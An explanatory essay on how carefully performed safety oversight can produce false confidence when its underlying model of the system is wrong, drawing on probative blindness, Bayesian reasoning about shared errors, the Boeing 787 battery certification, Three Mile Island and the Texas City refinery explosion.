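# How rigorous oversight produces false confidence when its model of the system is wrong

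## What does it mean for oversight to be sound and its model of the system wrong?

Inspectors examine structures, regulators certify aircraft, supervisors review banks' risk calculations, and AI developers test their products before release. All of this oversight relies on beliefs about how a system behaves and how it could fail. If those beliefs are false, people can do every check carefully, honestly record a pass each time, and grow more confident while the real danger goes unchecked. Sociologists and engineers have studied such failures since the 1970s, mostly by reading the reports of accident inquiries.

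Suppose a road authority owns a steel bridge, and its managers believe that rust is what could bring it down. Every week without fail, a trained inspector walks the span, examines the joints for corrosion and files a report. Twice a year an auditor checks her records against the manual and finds them in order. After five years the managers have 260 clean reports. But the bridge's actual weakness is metal fatigue. Passing lorries flex a row of welds thousands of times a day, and the welds are cracking under intact paint. All 260 reports are true, because there is no rust. They have almost no bearing on whether the bridge will stand, but they have made the managers more confident that it will.

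The inspector carried out the procedure properly, and anyone can confirm this from the files. But the procedure is based on a false picture of the bridge, and the files can't show that it is false because they only cover rust. That picture is the system model, the beliefs, written or tacit, that overseers hold about how a system works and how it can fail. A premise is an assumption in the system model on which a safety conclusion depends. The managers' false premise is that a bridge free of rust is safe. Whether the procedure was carried out properly and whether the system model is true are independent questions, so there are four possible combinations of answers.

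| | System model true | System model false |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure sound** | Managers know that fatigue is the danger, and inspectors search the welds properly. A clean report is good evidence of safety. | Inspectors search properly for rust, but fatigue is the danger. A clean report is accurate and nearly worthless as evidence of safety. |
| **Procedure unsound** | Managers know that fatigue is the danger, but inspectors skip or rush their visits. | Inspectors skip or rush their visits, and would have looked for rust anyway. |

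Oversight is "sound" here only in the sense that competent people did the work as designed and recorded it honestly. Their model of the system can still be wrong, and the usual remedy for bad oversight, checking the work against the manual, won't correct it. An auditor will catch skipped visits and copied reports, but he will find nothing wrong with weekly rust inspections even if the welds are cracking, and he will add another clean report to the file. Reform can even make matters worse. Managers who discover sloppy rust inspections and tighten them have fixed only one of two faults, but they may well feel entitled to more confidence than before while the welds continue to crack.

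A real case from aviation is similar. On April 28, 1988, a Boeing 737 flying as Aloha Airlines Flight 243 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. According to *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010), engineers knew that the skin of some early 737s tended to crack, but believed that no crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches, the largest tear the design could safely contain, between maintenance inspections. In fact, a string of barely perceptible cracks along a line of rivets could abruptly join into a single crack longer than that. The case is less clear-cut than the bridge because the investigators also faulted Aloha's maintenance programme, though the airline said it had complied with every relevant federal mandate. Downer thinks the engineers' belief was well founded by the standards of the time, and calls such events epistemic accidents.

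Oversight that targets the right danger still rests on assumptions. Managers who send inspectors to look for fatigue cracks assume that the inspectors will find them. American bridge inspection relies mainly on the human eye, yet the US Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) begins by acknowledging that nobody had comprehensively studied the method's reliability since national standards were introduced thirty years earlier. *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking*, which describes 30 hands-on inspections of specimens with known cracks, also states that inspectors' actual ability to find defects in the field is unknown. Detection rates in those trials varied with inspectors' training and experience, the temperature, and the time they spent.

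Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, argue that safety management always rests on underlying models, explicit or implicit, which direct attention to some issues and away from others. Overseers therefore cannot avoid the problem by working without a model. Reiman and Rollenhagen write that major accidents have proved such models wrong, but that people sometimes explain an accident in a way that preserves the old model. Tacit assumptions are the hardest to catch because nobody thinks of them as open to debate. One example, which they quote from a study of aviation, is the belief that following the procedures guarantees safety. The bridge managers made a specific version of this mistake.

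### The terms

Safety specialists distinguish assessment, which is meant to find out how safe a system is, from assurance, which is meant to show others that it is safe enough. Rae and Alexander (2017) point out in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* that a single activity often does both, and that regulators typically assume that whatever demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. That assumption fails on the bridge, because the weekly report would read the same whether the welds were whole or half cracked through. False assurance is confidence in safety that the work behind it does not justify.

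A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safe AI* (2022) quotes a widely used definition that requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application and operating environment. An argument can meet all three requirements and still start from a false premise, at least if "valid" is used in the logical sense, which means only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

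An AI model is a trained AI system, such as a large language model, and is distinct from the system model its overseers hold in their heads. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A safety framework is an AI developer's published rules linking evaluation results to required safeguards. Developers can also write safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that these generally make a yes-or-no claim, for example that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which leaves decision-makers unsure how far to believe it. The paper proposes checking that the argument is logically sound and complete, then expressing belief in the top claim as a probability, so that a developer can see which doubts matter most and when the assurance work is sufficient. This is better than a simple yes, but the probability can only reflect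 doubts that somebody thought of, and the bridge managers would have given a high one if asked.

### From incubation to probative blindness

According to Downer, the causes of technological disasters were left almost entirely to engineers until the late 1970s. The British sociologist Barry Turner changed that. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Turner studied the public inquiries into three major disasters and found rigid institutional beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders, decoy problems that drew attention from larger ones, and a tendency to play down emerging danger. He used the term "incubation" for the period in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed, until a precipitating event exposes them. The retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out his full sequence, which begins with an organisation in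 a "normal" state, where precautions match what everyone believes about the world. It also includes his remark that organisations coordinate by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". Others built on the idea or reached similar ones. In *Disaster Incubation*, Ansell traces it through the psychologist James Reason's latent errors (1990), which lie undetected in an organisation's management, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan's normalisation of deviance (1996), in which a group gradually accepts a warning sign as routine, to Sidney Dekker's account of organisations that drift away from safe practice (2011). Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984, worked separately from Turner and disagreed with him on one point, arguing that some disasters in complex systems come from chance combinations of trivial faults that nobody could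 have recognised as warnings. In *Man-made disasters* (2000), Pidgeon and O'Leary describe organisational accidents in general as growing from latent errors and events "at odds with the culturally taken for granted".

Turner prescribed safety analysis as a cure for this blindness. Rae and Alexander start from the awkward fact that many major accidents came after a great deal of safety analysis, some of it voluminous. They therefore look at single activities, such as one test or one review on a particular date, and ask what each did to people's beliefs. An activity exhibits probative blindness, in their definition, if it gives stakeholders "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They break this into three conditions:

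1. Somebody carried out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
2. People intended the activity to provide new information about safety, or believed that it did.
3. The organisation's belief about safety did not change as a result.

Whether an activity counts as blind depends on what the people who decide about designs and operations believe, and they are often not the people doing the test. An analysis that worries the engineer but reassures the managers who receive it is blind. The label applies to a particular use of a technique, not to the technique itself, so a fault tree analysis can be informative on one project and blind on another.

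Read literally, the third condition catches too much. A good crack test on a healthy bridge also leaves everyone believing what they believed before, and there is nothing blind about it. Rae and Alexander keep the truth of the belief out of their definition on purpose, because people can usually judge it only in hindsight. In their own study of four accidents they narrow the net by counting only activities that the accident documents link to a proximate cause. That gives them four criteria, and four contrasting categories that each fail exactly one. On the bridge the contrasts would look like this:

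- Activity not performed: the manual called for an ultrasonic test of the welds, and nobody did it.
- Danger recognised but not acted on, which Rae and Alexander call "neither blind nor safe": an inspector reported a cracked weld, the managers believed her, and they kept the bridge open.
- Activity never meant to inform: a crew repainted the steel, which may protect it but is no way of learning about it.
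- Activity irrelevant to the accident: an electrician tested the lighting.

The third category needs a qualification. If everyone expected a check to find nothing because they thought there was nothing to find, they still regarded it as a real check, so it can still count as blind.

### What a case has to show

Probative blindness is a broader category than sound oversight with a wrong model of the system, because it also includes checks that people botched or whose results they explained away. Rae and Alexander list several such mechanisms. A real case fits the narrower description if people did the check, those who relied on it believed it could reveal the danger, and the premise linking a pass to safety was false.

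One of the four accidents in their study, the battery failures on Boeing's 787, nearly meets this standard. In November 2006 the battery maker GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a lithium-ion battery to short-circuit it, and concluded that a short in one cell would neither spread to the others nor start a fire. That conclusion informed the design of the battery enclosure and the risk assessment. The US National Transportation Safety Board later reported that Boeing had estimated less than one battery smoke event in 10 million flight hours. Boeing reviewed GS Yuasa's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reviewed Boeing's analysis. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours, two aircraft had battery failures within nine days of each other, and overheating spread from cell to cell in both. At the estimated rate, the chance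 of even one smoke event in that many hours was less than about one in 190.

People ran the test and believed it, but its premise was false. The procedure was not entirely sound either. GS Yuasa had run the test below the battery's maximum operating temperature, on a development unit and in a setup that did not fully represent the aircraft. The company also scanned every finished battery for debris and wrinkled windings, but the scanners' resolution was too low to show them. The 787 is therefore mostly a case of sound procedure with a false system model, though the procedure was partly unsound too. Most real cases are similarly mixed. The proportions matter because better discipline would have fixed the scanner settings, but nobody would have designed a harder test of the premise until somebody doubted it.

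The overseers may also have known about the risk. Rae and Alexander work from the assumption that people acted reasonably on their beliefs, and they concede that looking back at actions alone cannot show whether people acted reasonably on false beliefs or negligently on true ones. Their treatment of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after insulating foam had struck its wing, depends on this assumption. Some language in the accident board's report supports the reading that managers irresponsibly accepted a known risk. Rae and Alexander found no direct evidence for that reading and classed the earlier foam reviews as blind, but a less charitable reader could disagree.

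The most helpful evidence in such disputes is a record from before the accident that makes sense only if its writers held the false belief. The one-in-10-million figure for the 787 is a fair example. It rested on Boeing's belief that overheating in one cell would not spread to the next, but accident investigators later criticised the safety analysis for never identifying that belief as an assumption.

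## Why can more checks raise confidence without adding knowledge?

The bridge managers took 260 clean reports as strong evidence because they assumed that an unsafe bridge would have produced at least a few bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much hangs on that assumption. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

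odds of danger after a pass = odds of danger before × (chance that a dangerous system passes ÷ chance that a safe system passes)

A check's detection power is the probability that a dangerous system would fail it. A check with 90% detection power passes one dangerous system in ten. If it also passes every safe system, a pass divides the odds that the system is dangerous by ten. With 20% detection power, a pass lowers those odds by only a fifth. With zero detection power, dangerous and safe systems pass equally often, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

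The rust inspections had roughly zero chance of detecting fatigue, so 260 clean reports should have left the odds of a fatigue failure roughly unchanged. But suppose the managers had assumed that each inspection had a modest 10% chance of catching whatever might bring the bridge down, and that the weeks were independent. They would have multiplied the odds of danger by 0.9 for every clean report and concluded, after five years, that the odds had fallen by a factor of nearly 800 billion. Their arithmetic would have been correct, but the 10% was wrong, and they could not have discovered that from the reports.

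A check can also reject systems regularly and still be worthless. If a test rejects three in ten dangerous systems and three in ten safe ones, it will look demanding, and engineers will spend time dealing with the failures, but a pass is no evidence that a system is safe. An organisation's own records seldom reveal this, because they show one overall pass rate and nobody yet knows which systems are dangerous. Someone has to try the check on systems with known faults to learn how often it detects them.

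### Four approvals and one premise

Suppose a system is dangerous only if a particular premise is false, and there is a 5% chance that it is. Four teams review the system and all four pass it. If each team has 90% detection power, never rejects a safe system and errs independently of the others, a dangerous system would slip past all four with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of danger after four passes is then

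(0.05 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.05 × 0.0001 + 0.95) ≈ 0.000005

which is about 0.0005%, or 1 in 190,000.

Now suppose all four teams take the premise for granted, so none of them can see the fault. A dangerous system then passes every time, and the chance that an approved system is dangerous becomes 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95), which is still 5%. This is a shared error, a mistake that several checks make because they rest on the same premise. The file contains four approvals whether or not the checks are independent, and a manager who wrongly assumes they are will underestimate the danger by a factor of about 9,500.

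Most real reviewers fall between these extremes. The third column below is for reviewers who are independent except that, if the premise is false, there is a 10% chance that none of them can detect the error.

| Approvals | Chance of danger if reviewers err independently | With a 10% chance of a common blind spot | If all reviewers accept the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
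| 1 | 0.52% | 0.99% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.053% | 0.57% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.0005% | 0.52% | 5% |

With a possible common blind spot, the second approval helps somewhat and the later ones hardly at all. A hundred more would leave the chance of danger at 0.52%, because nearly all of the remaining danger lies in the case where every reviewer has the same blind spot. A single reviewer who questioned the premise would do more good than the hundred. Nor does working for different companies make reviewers independent, if each starts from the previous one's summary. (Lenders make the same mistake when they treat borrowers who would default together as separate risks.)

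The four reviews may still catch arithmetic slips or missing documents, so they justify more confidence about those points but not about the premise.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The 5% in that example was simply given. Safety reports usually offer no such figure, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from leaving it out. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, they do so on the supposition that their argument is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

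P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The experts' report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it were. The second term comes to one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. More work of the same kind won't help much. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

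It is reasonable to allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that a scientific paper is seriously wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious error, though they acknowledge that the hard sciences may do better.

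They also distinguish three places where an argument can fail: the general theory, the mathematical model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. Rechecking the calculation can't catch errors in the other two. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed at the level of theory, because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. Either kind of mistake can make an overseer's model of the system wrong.

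Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle accelerators, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, physicists had put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument needed around 30 steps. If each step had just a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the physicists' estimate.

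The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or any visible star. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. As a check, it had no power to detect a failure, since nobody would have been around to record one. By then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed report.

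The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds, although Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety analysis, gave a figure of less than 1 in 10^40 in a talk. The analysis has three layers. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and any danger from charged ones made by cosmic rays would already be evident. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have visibly destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago.

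Ord and colleagues praised this design because each layer covers for a failure of the one before, but they thought it fell short. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that would justify so low a figure. They stressed that the numbers are illustrative. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, which is a much weaker claim than that the collider was likely to do harm.

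### The Boeing 787 battery

With Boeing's 787, unlike the LHC, we can compare an estimate with a record of failures. The aircraft had two battery failures in January 2013. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the first, and its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), traces the certification in detail.

The FAA knew that its battery rules did not cover lithium-ion technology, and in 2007 it issued nine special conditions for the 787. Boeing classed a battery fire as catastrophic, so its probability had to be below 1 in a billion per flight hour. It classed venting (an overheated cell releasing its contents) or smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of 1 in 10 million. Boeing's analysis identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire, so the engineers concentrated their fire protection on overcharging. They thought a short circuit inside a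 cell might make that cell vent but would cause nothing worse.

This conclusion depended on two premises. One was that overheating in a single cell would not spread, and the main evidence for it was GS Yuasa's 2006 nail test. The company tested the battery at the temperature of the equipment bay on a typical flight, about 10 to 15°C, and without the wire that grounds the battery case on the aircraft. After the failures, American and Japanese investigators drove nails into 787 batteries under other conditions:

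| | Battery case not grounded | Battery case grounded, as on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| **30°C** | Overheating did not spread | Overheating spread |
| **70°C, the maximum operating temperature** | Overheating spread | Overheating spread |

The 2006 test fits the one combination that passed. *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014), the Japan Transport Safety Board's report on the second failure, concludes that the test very likely passed because the case was not grounded. Investigators think that in the failure itself, a swelling cell touched a metal bar, and current then arced through the grounded case and spread the heat. A few batteries can't establish exact probabilities, but the results suggest that the nail test was unlikely to detect the danger that mattered.

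Other tests seemed to confirm that a failure in one cell would not spread to its neighbours. In July 2009 a cell vented by accident during a test of the whole electrical system, and the cells around it stayed intact. GS Yuasa also ran abuse tests, putting batteries through external short circuits, overcharging and overdischarging. A Boeing witness later cited these results and the nail test as showing no spread. But according to the NTSB, the 2009 test was not designed to examine spreading, and none of the abuse tests had driven a cell into thermal runaway, the self-sustaining overheating in question. The abuse tests could therefore hardly have shown whether it would spread.

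The second premise concerned how often a cell would vent at all. Boeing based its one-in-10-million estimate on GS Yuasa's record of about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. This method was normal practice for parts that work under similar stresses, but the NTSB found no documented comparison of the stresses in a factory installation with those in an aircraft, where, for instance, pressure changes on every flight.

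Factory inspection might have provided a separate safeguard if the scans of finished cells had been sharp enough. GS Yuasa rejected fewer than 1% of the cells, which can mean either that few had defects or that the inspectors couldn't see them. The NTSB leaned towards the second explanation, and its own scans and dissections of other cells found wrinkles and folds. GS Yuasa didn't know that its scans might miss debris. Investigators never established what caused the short circuit in either aircraft, so a missed defect is only a possible cause.

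Boeing and the FAA then carried out their reviews, with some Boeing staff authorised to act for the FAA. The NTSB calls these multiple independent reviews, and they were at least partly independent organisationally, but none caught the unsupported premise about spreading. The minutes the NTSB could obtain from monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA contain no discussion of it. Thales, the French company that supplied the power system, audited GS Yuasa twice and closed all 11 discrepancies it found, none of which concerned how GS Yuasa made the cells. The FAA never audited GS Yuasa before the failures, because it considered the battery redundant and therefore not critical. *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* (AIN, 2013) reports that in April 2013 Dorenda Baker, a senior FAA official, still described the certification process as "robust".

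At the estimated rate, 52,000 flight hours should have produced about 0.005 ventings. The fleet had two, or about 385 times as many. Two events are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and ending the count just after the second one exaggerates it. But the Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three in under 250,000 hours, which is still at least 120 times the estimated rate. The third came in January 2014, after Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in steel. According to FlightGlobal, Japan's aviation authority found that two of the three new layers of protection had worked as intended and that the aircraft was never at risk.

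Ord and colleagues' formula shows how much doubt about the premises would have mattered. If the premises had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, and batteries vented at the observed rate in that case, the second term would be 1/1,000 × 2/52,000, or about 4 in 100 million per flight hour. That would raise the venting estimate by some 40%. The same doubt matters more for fire. Only the first battery showed flames, so the observed rate of fire was one in 52,000 hours. A thousandth of that is about 2 in 100 million, roughly twenty times the permitted maximum. To stay within the limit, Boeing would have needed to be about 99.995% sure of its premises.

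Using the observed rate here is hindsight, since nobody had it before January 2013. But the same calculation can be done with figures Boeing had. If the venting estimate was right, but overheating could spread and every venting ended in fire, the chance of fire would be 1 in 10 million per flight hour, a hundred times the limit. On Boeing's own numbers, then, the battery met the limit only if the chance that overheating could spread was no more than 1 in 100. An engineer could have asked in 2009 whether one nail test on one development battery justified 99% confidence that it would not spread. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing was following called for extra conservatism where a critical assumption could not be fully justified.

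### How much doubt is reasonable?

Nobody can accurately measure the chance that an argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues admit. Retraction rates in biomedical journals are a particularly poor guide to the reliability of a battery test. The calculation above partly avoids this problem because we can use it to find how small the doubt would have to be for the decision to stand, and then judge whether the evidence supports that much confidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with those of the space shuttle Challenger, adds that the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough expert judgements. Leaving the doubt out of the calculation treats it as zero, which is certainly wrong.

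A flaw in a safety argument also does not make the danger real. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the collider argument, and when they repaired it they got a risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* argues that if someone has misunderstood a lottery, perhaps because the draw is fixed, that gives no reason to think it is fixed in favour of one particular ticket holder. When an argument fails, people are left with whatever they had reason to believe without it. In the formula, P(X|not A), the probability of X if the argument is wrong, can be tiny. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt will usually push it up.

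How far to raise the risk estimate depends on the case, and the formula is much more persuasive for the battery than for the LHC. The battery gave good reasons for concern even without the nail test. The FAA had written in 2006 that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to internal failures that lead to runaway heating, and a 787 development battery caught fire while charging in the same month as the nail test. The LHC had no comparable record, and Ord and colleagues' conclusion about it rests largely on a number that they concede almost nobody knows how to set.

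The remaining worry is that anyone can invent a small probability of something terrible and use it to forbid whatever they dislike. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough threatened loss outweighs any implausibility. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, complains that people who invoke unspecified dangers to argue for closing particle colliders do science a disservice. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply their method to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

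That last calculation shows how rigid the method is, which will not reassure anyone who already thinks it is too easy to abuse. The pencil reply is better because it requires a mechanism. GS Yuasa, which built the 787's battery, knew the mechanism and had put space and insulation between the cells to stop heat from spreading, but the qualification tests never checked whether these measures worked.

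## Why do people trust instruments that read normal?

The engineers who certified the 787's battery worked for years and could have rechecked any step of their argument, but operators in a control room may have only minutes, and they know the state of the plant mostly through its instruments. In 1979 and in 2005, operators at American plants acted on a level reading while the danger it was supposed to reveal grew.

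### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had two pressurised water reactors, in which water carries heat away from the core and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, controls the pressure. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), operators learned to watch the water level in that tank and to take a high level as a sign that the system had enough water.

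The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, 1979) reconstructed the accident in Unit 2. At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and eight seconds into the accident the control rods dropped and stopped the fission. All of this was normal, but the valve, which should have closed five seconds later, stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of what the system held.

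A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The light was a safety improvement. The President's Commission found that the plant had added it after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier. But the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. It could not detect a stuck valve because it would have looked the same whether or not the valve closed.

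The level reading did more harm. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He told the Commission that he had seen the pressurizer level climbing fast and thought "we were soon going to have a solid system". A solid system is completely full of water, which makes pressure hard to control and can damage equipment, and he had been trained to prevent it. But pressure had fallen so far that the water around the core soon began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the system as a whole was losing water, and the crew responded by draining off more.

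By 6:48 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core stood above the water. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) states that the tower's level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet. The night shift filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%, and the day shift resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. After a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, the day control board operator kept the tower's bottom outlet valve closed. For three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and almost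 none flowed out, yet the transmitter's reading fell.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Investigators later worked out the actual levels. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower and flowed through the relief valves to a vent stack, which released it into the open air. Six minutes later the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to a bulletin from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers.

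The reading fell because the transmitter worked by buoyancy, and nobody had calibrated it correctly for the liquid in the tower. Once liquid covered the whole instrument, adding more did not change the reading. Heating the liquid made it less dense, which reduced the buoyancy and lowered the reading.

The board operator expected the slow decline in the reading because, in his experience, the level dropped as the tower warmed up. A sudden jump to zero might have made him suspicious. A second high-level alarm, separate from the transmitter, should have sounded at 7.9 feet but didn't, which according to the CSB strengthened his belief in the reading. Nobody in operations knew the height at which it was meant to sound, so nobody could tell that it had failed. The first alarm had gone off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on throughout, but crews were used to that. Across 19 startups in five years, they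 had run the tower for more than 50 hours with the high-level alarm active.

The board operator could have discovered the error by subtracting the flow out of the tower from the flow in. At 10:10 a.m. his instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was false, but even if it had been correct, the tower would have been gaining nearly 28,000 gallons an hour, about 18% of its volume. The startup procedure did not include this comparison, and his display did not make the imbalance obvious.

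### A proxy and a premise

Operators needed to know whether water covered the core at Three Mile Island and how much liquid was in the tower at Texas City. At Three Mile Island, their instruments measured an electrical signal to a valve and the water level in the pressurizer, a neighbouring tank. At Texas City, a transmitter measured the buoyancy of a submerged object. These measurements are proxies, quantities that people can read in place of the ones they care about. People need a model of the system to infer the danger from a proxy. Here, the inferences were that the valve is shut if its power is off, the core is covered if the pressurizer is full, and the liquid is in the bottom 9 feet if the transmitter reads below 100%.

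People come to rely on premises like these because they usually hold. Each ordinary day at a reactor gives the crew another reason to think that a high pressurizer level means a full system. But water doesn't boil in the core on ordinary days, so those days don't test what the level would do if boiling began. George Kunder, a senior engineer who reached the control room at about 4:45 a.m., told the Commission that he had never seen the level go so high while pressure was low. The crew had not seen the combination in their training simulations either. Devanney goes further in *A Little Background*, a blog post that cites the Commission's report, writing that the training simulator always moved pressure and level in the same direction. If so, the operators had practised on a simulator that had the false premise built in.

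Both crews were also worried about the opposite danger, and a person who fears only one error will read any movement away from it as good news. At Three Mile Island, the crew worried about having too much water while they were losing it. At Texas City, the operators worried about too little liquid, because losing the flow from the bottom of the tower could damage the furnace. Over the 19 startups, the high-level alarm went off 65 times and the low-level alarm nine times, and the CSB infers that operators knew the risks of a low level but not those of a high one.

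Better instruments would have helped, though the commissioners disagreed about how much. The Three Mile Island Commission found that several instruments went off their scales and were not designed to track an accident. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Commission, objected in a supplementary statement that the instruments' range was adequate for diagnosing the problem. In his view, the control room displayed too little of that range and the operators misread some of what they saw. But a wider scale on the pressurizer gauge would not have shown anyone that the pressurizer level no longer indicated how much water was in the core.

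### How a first diagnosis survives

The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of other evidence. They explained some of it away and failed to see what the rest meant:

- The drain pipe below the relief valve was far too hot. One procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered about 230°F. He put it down to residual heat, and the pipe usually ran hot anyway because of a small leak.
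- At 4:11 a.m. an alarm reported high water in the sump of the containment building. Frederick had the sump pumps stopped because he did not know where the water was coming from.
- At 4:20 a.m. instruments counted more neutrons in the core than normal, a sign of steam bubbles. The crew did not recognise it.
- Shortly after 5:00 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake, because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared for the pumps and turned them off, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

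In *Fixation Errors* (1990), Véronique De Keyser and David Woods named this pattern the fixation error, a failure to revise an assessment of a situation as contrary evidence comes in. People keep their first assessment because it is usually reasonable. In one form of the error, they hold on to a single explanation and bend each new fact to fit it. In another, they try many explanations but never the right one. In a third, they insist that nothing is seriously wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island came closest to the first form, because they kept believing that a valve was closed and the system was full.

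A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what they lost by considering each reading separately. Suppose each of the four readings had a one-in-four chance of appearing with the valve shut and was nearly certain to appear with it open. Any one reading could then have an innocent cause, but if those causes were independent, the chance of all four appearing together with the valve shut would be 1 in 256. This comparison is much easier to make on paper than it was at 5:00 a.m. More than 100 alarms had sounded, the operators had no way to pick out the important ones, and the printer that logged them was running over an hour behind. Craig Faust, the other operator, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

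The habit continued past the first hours and the first crew. At 1:50 p.m., with senior staff now in the room, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building. People heard a thud, and a chart recorded a pressure spike of 28 pounds per square inch. They took the noise for a slamming ventilation damper and dismissed the spike as a possible instrument malfunction. They judged this correct reading, like the misleading gauge they had trusted all morning, by whether it fitted what they already believed.

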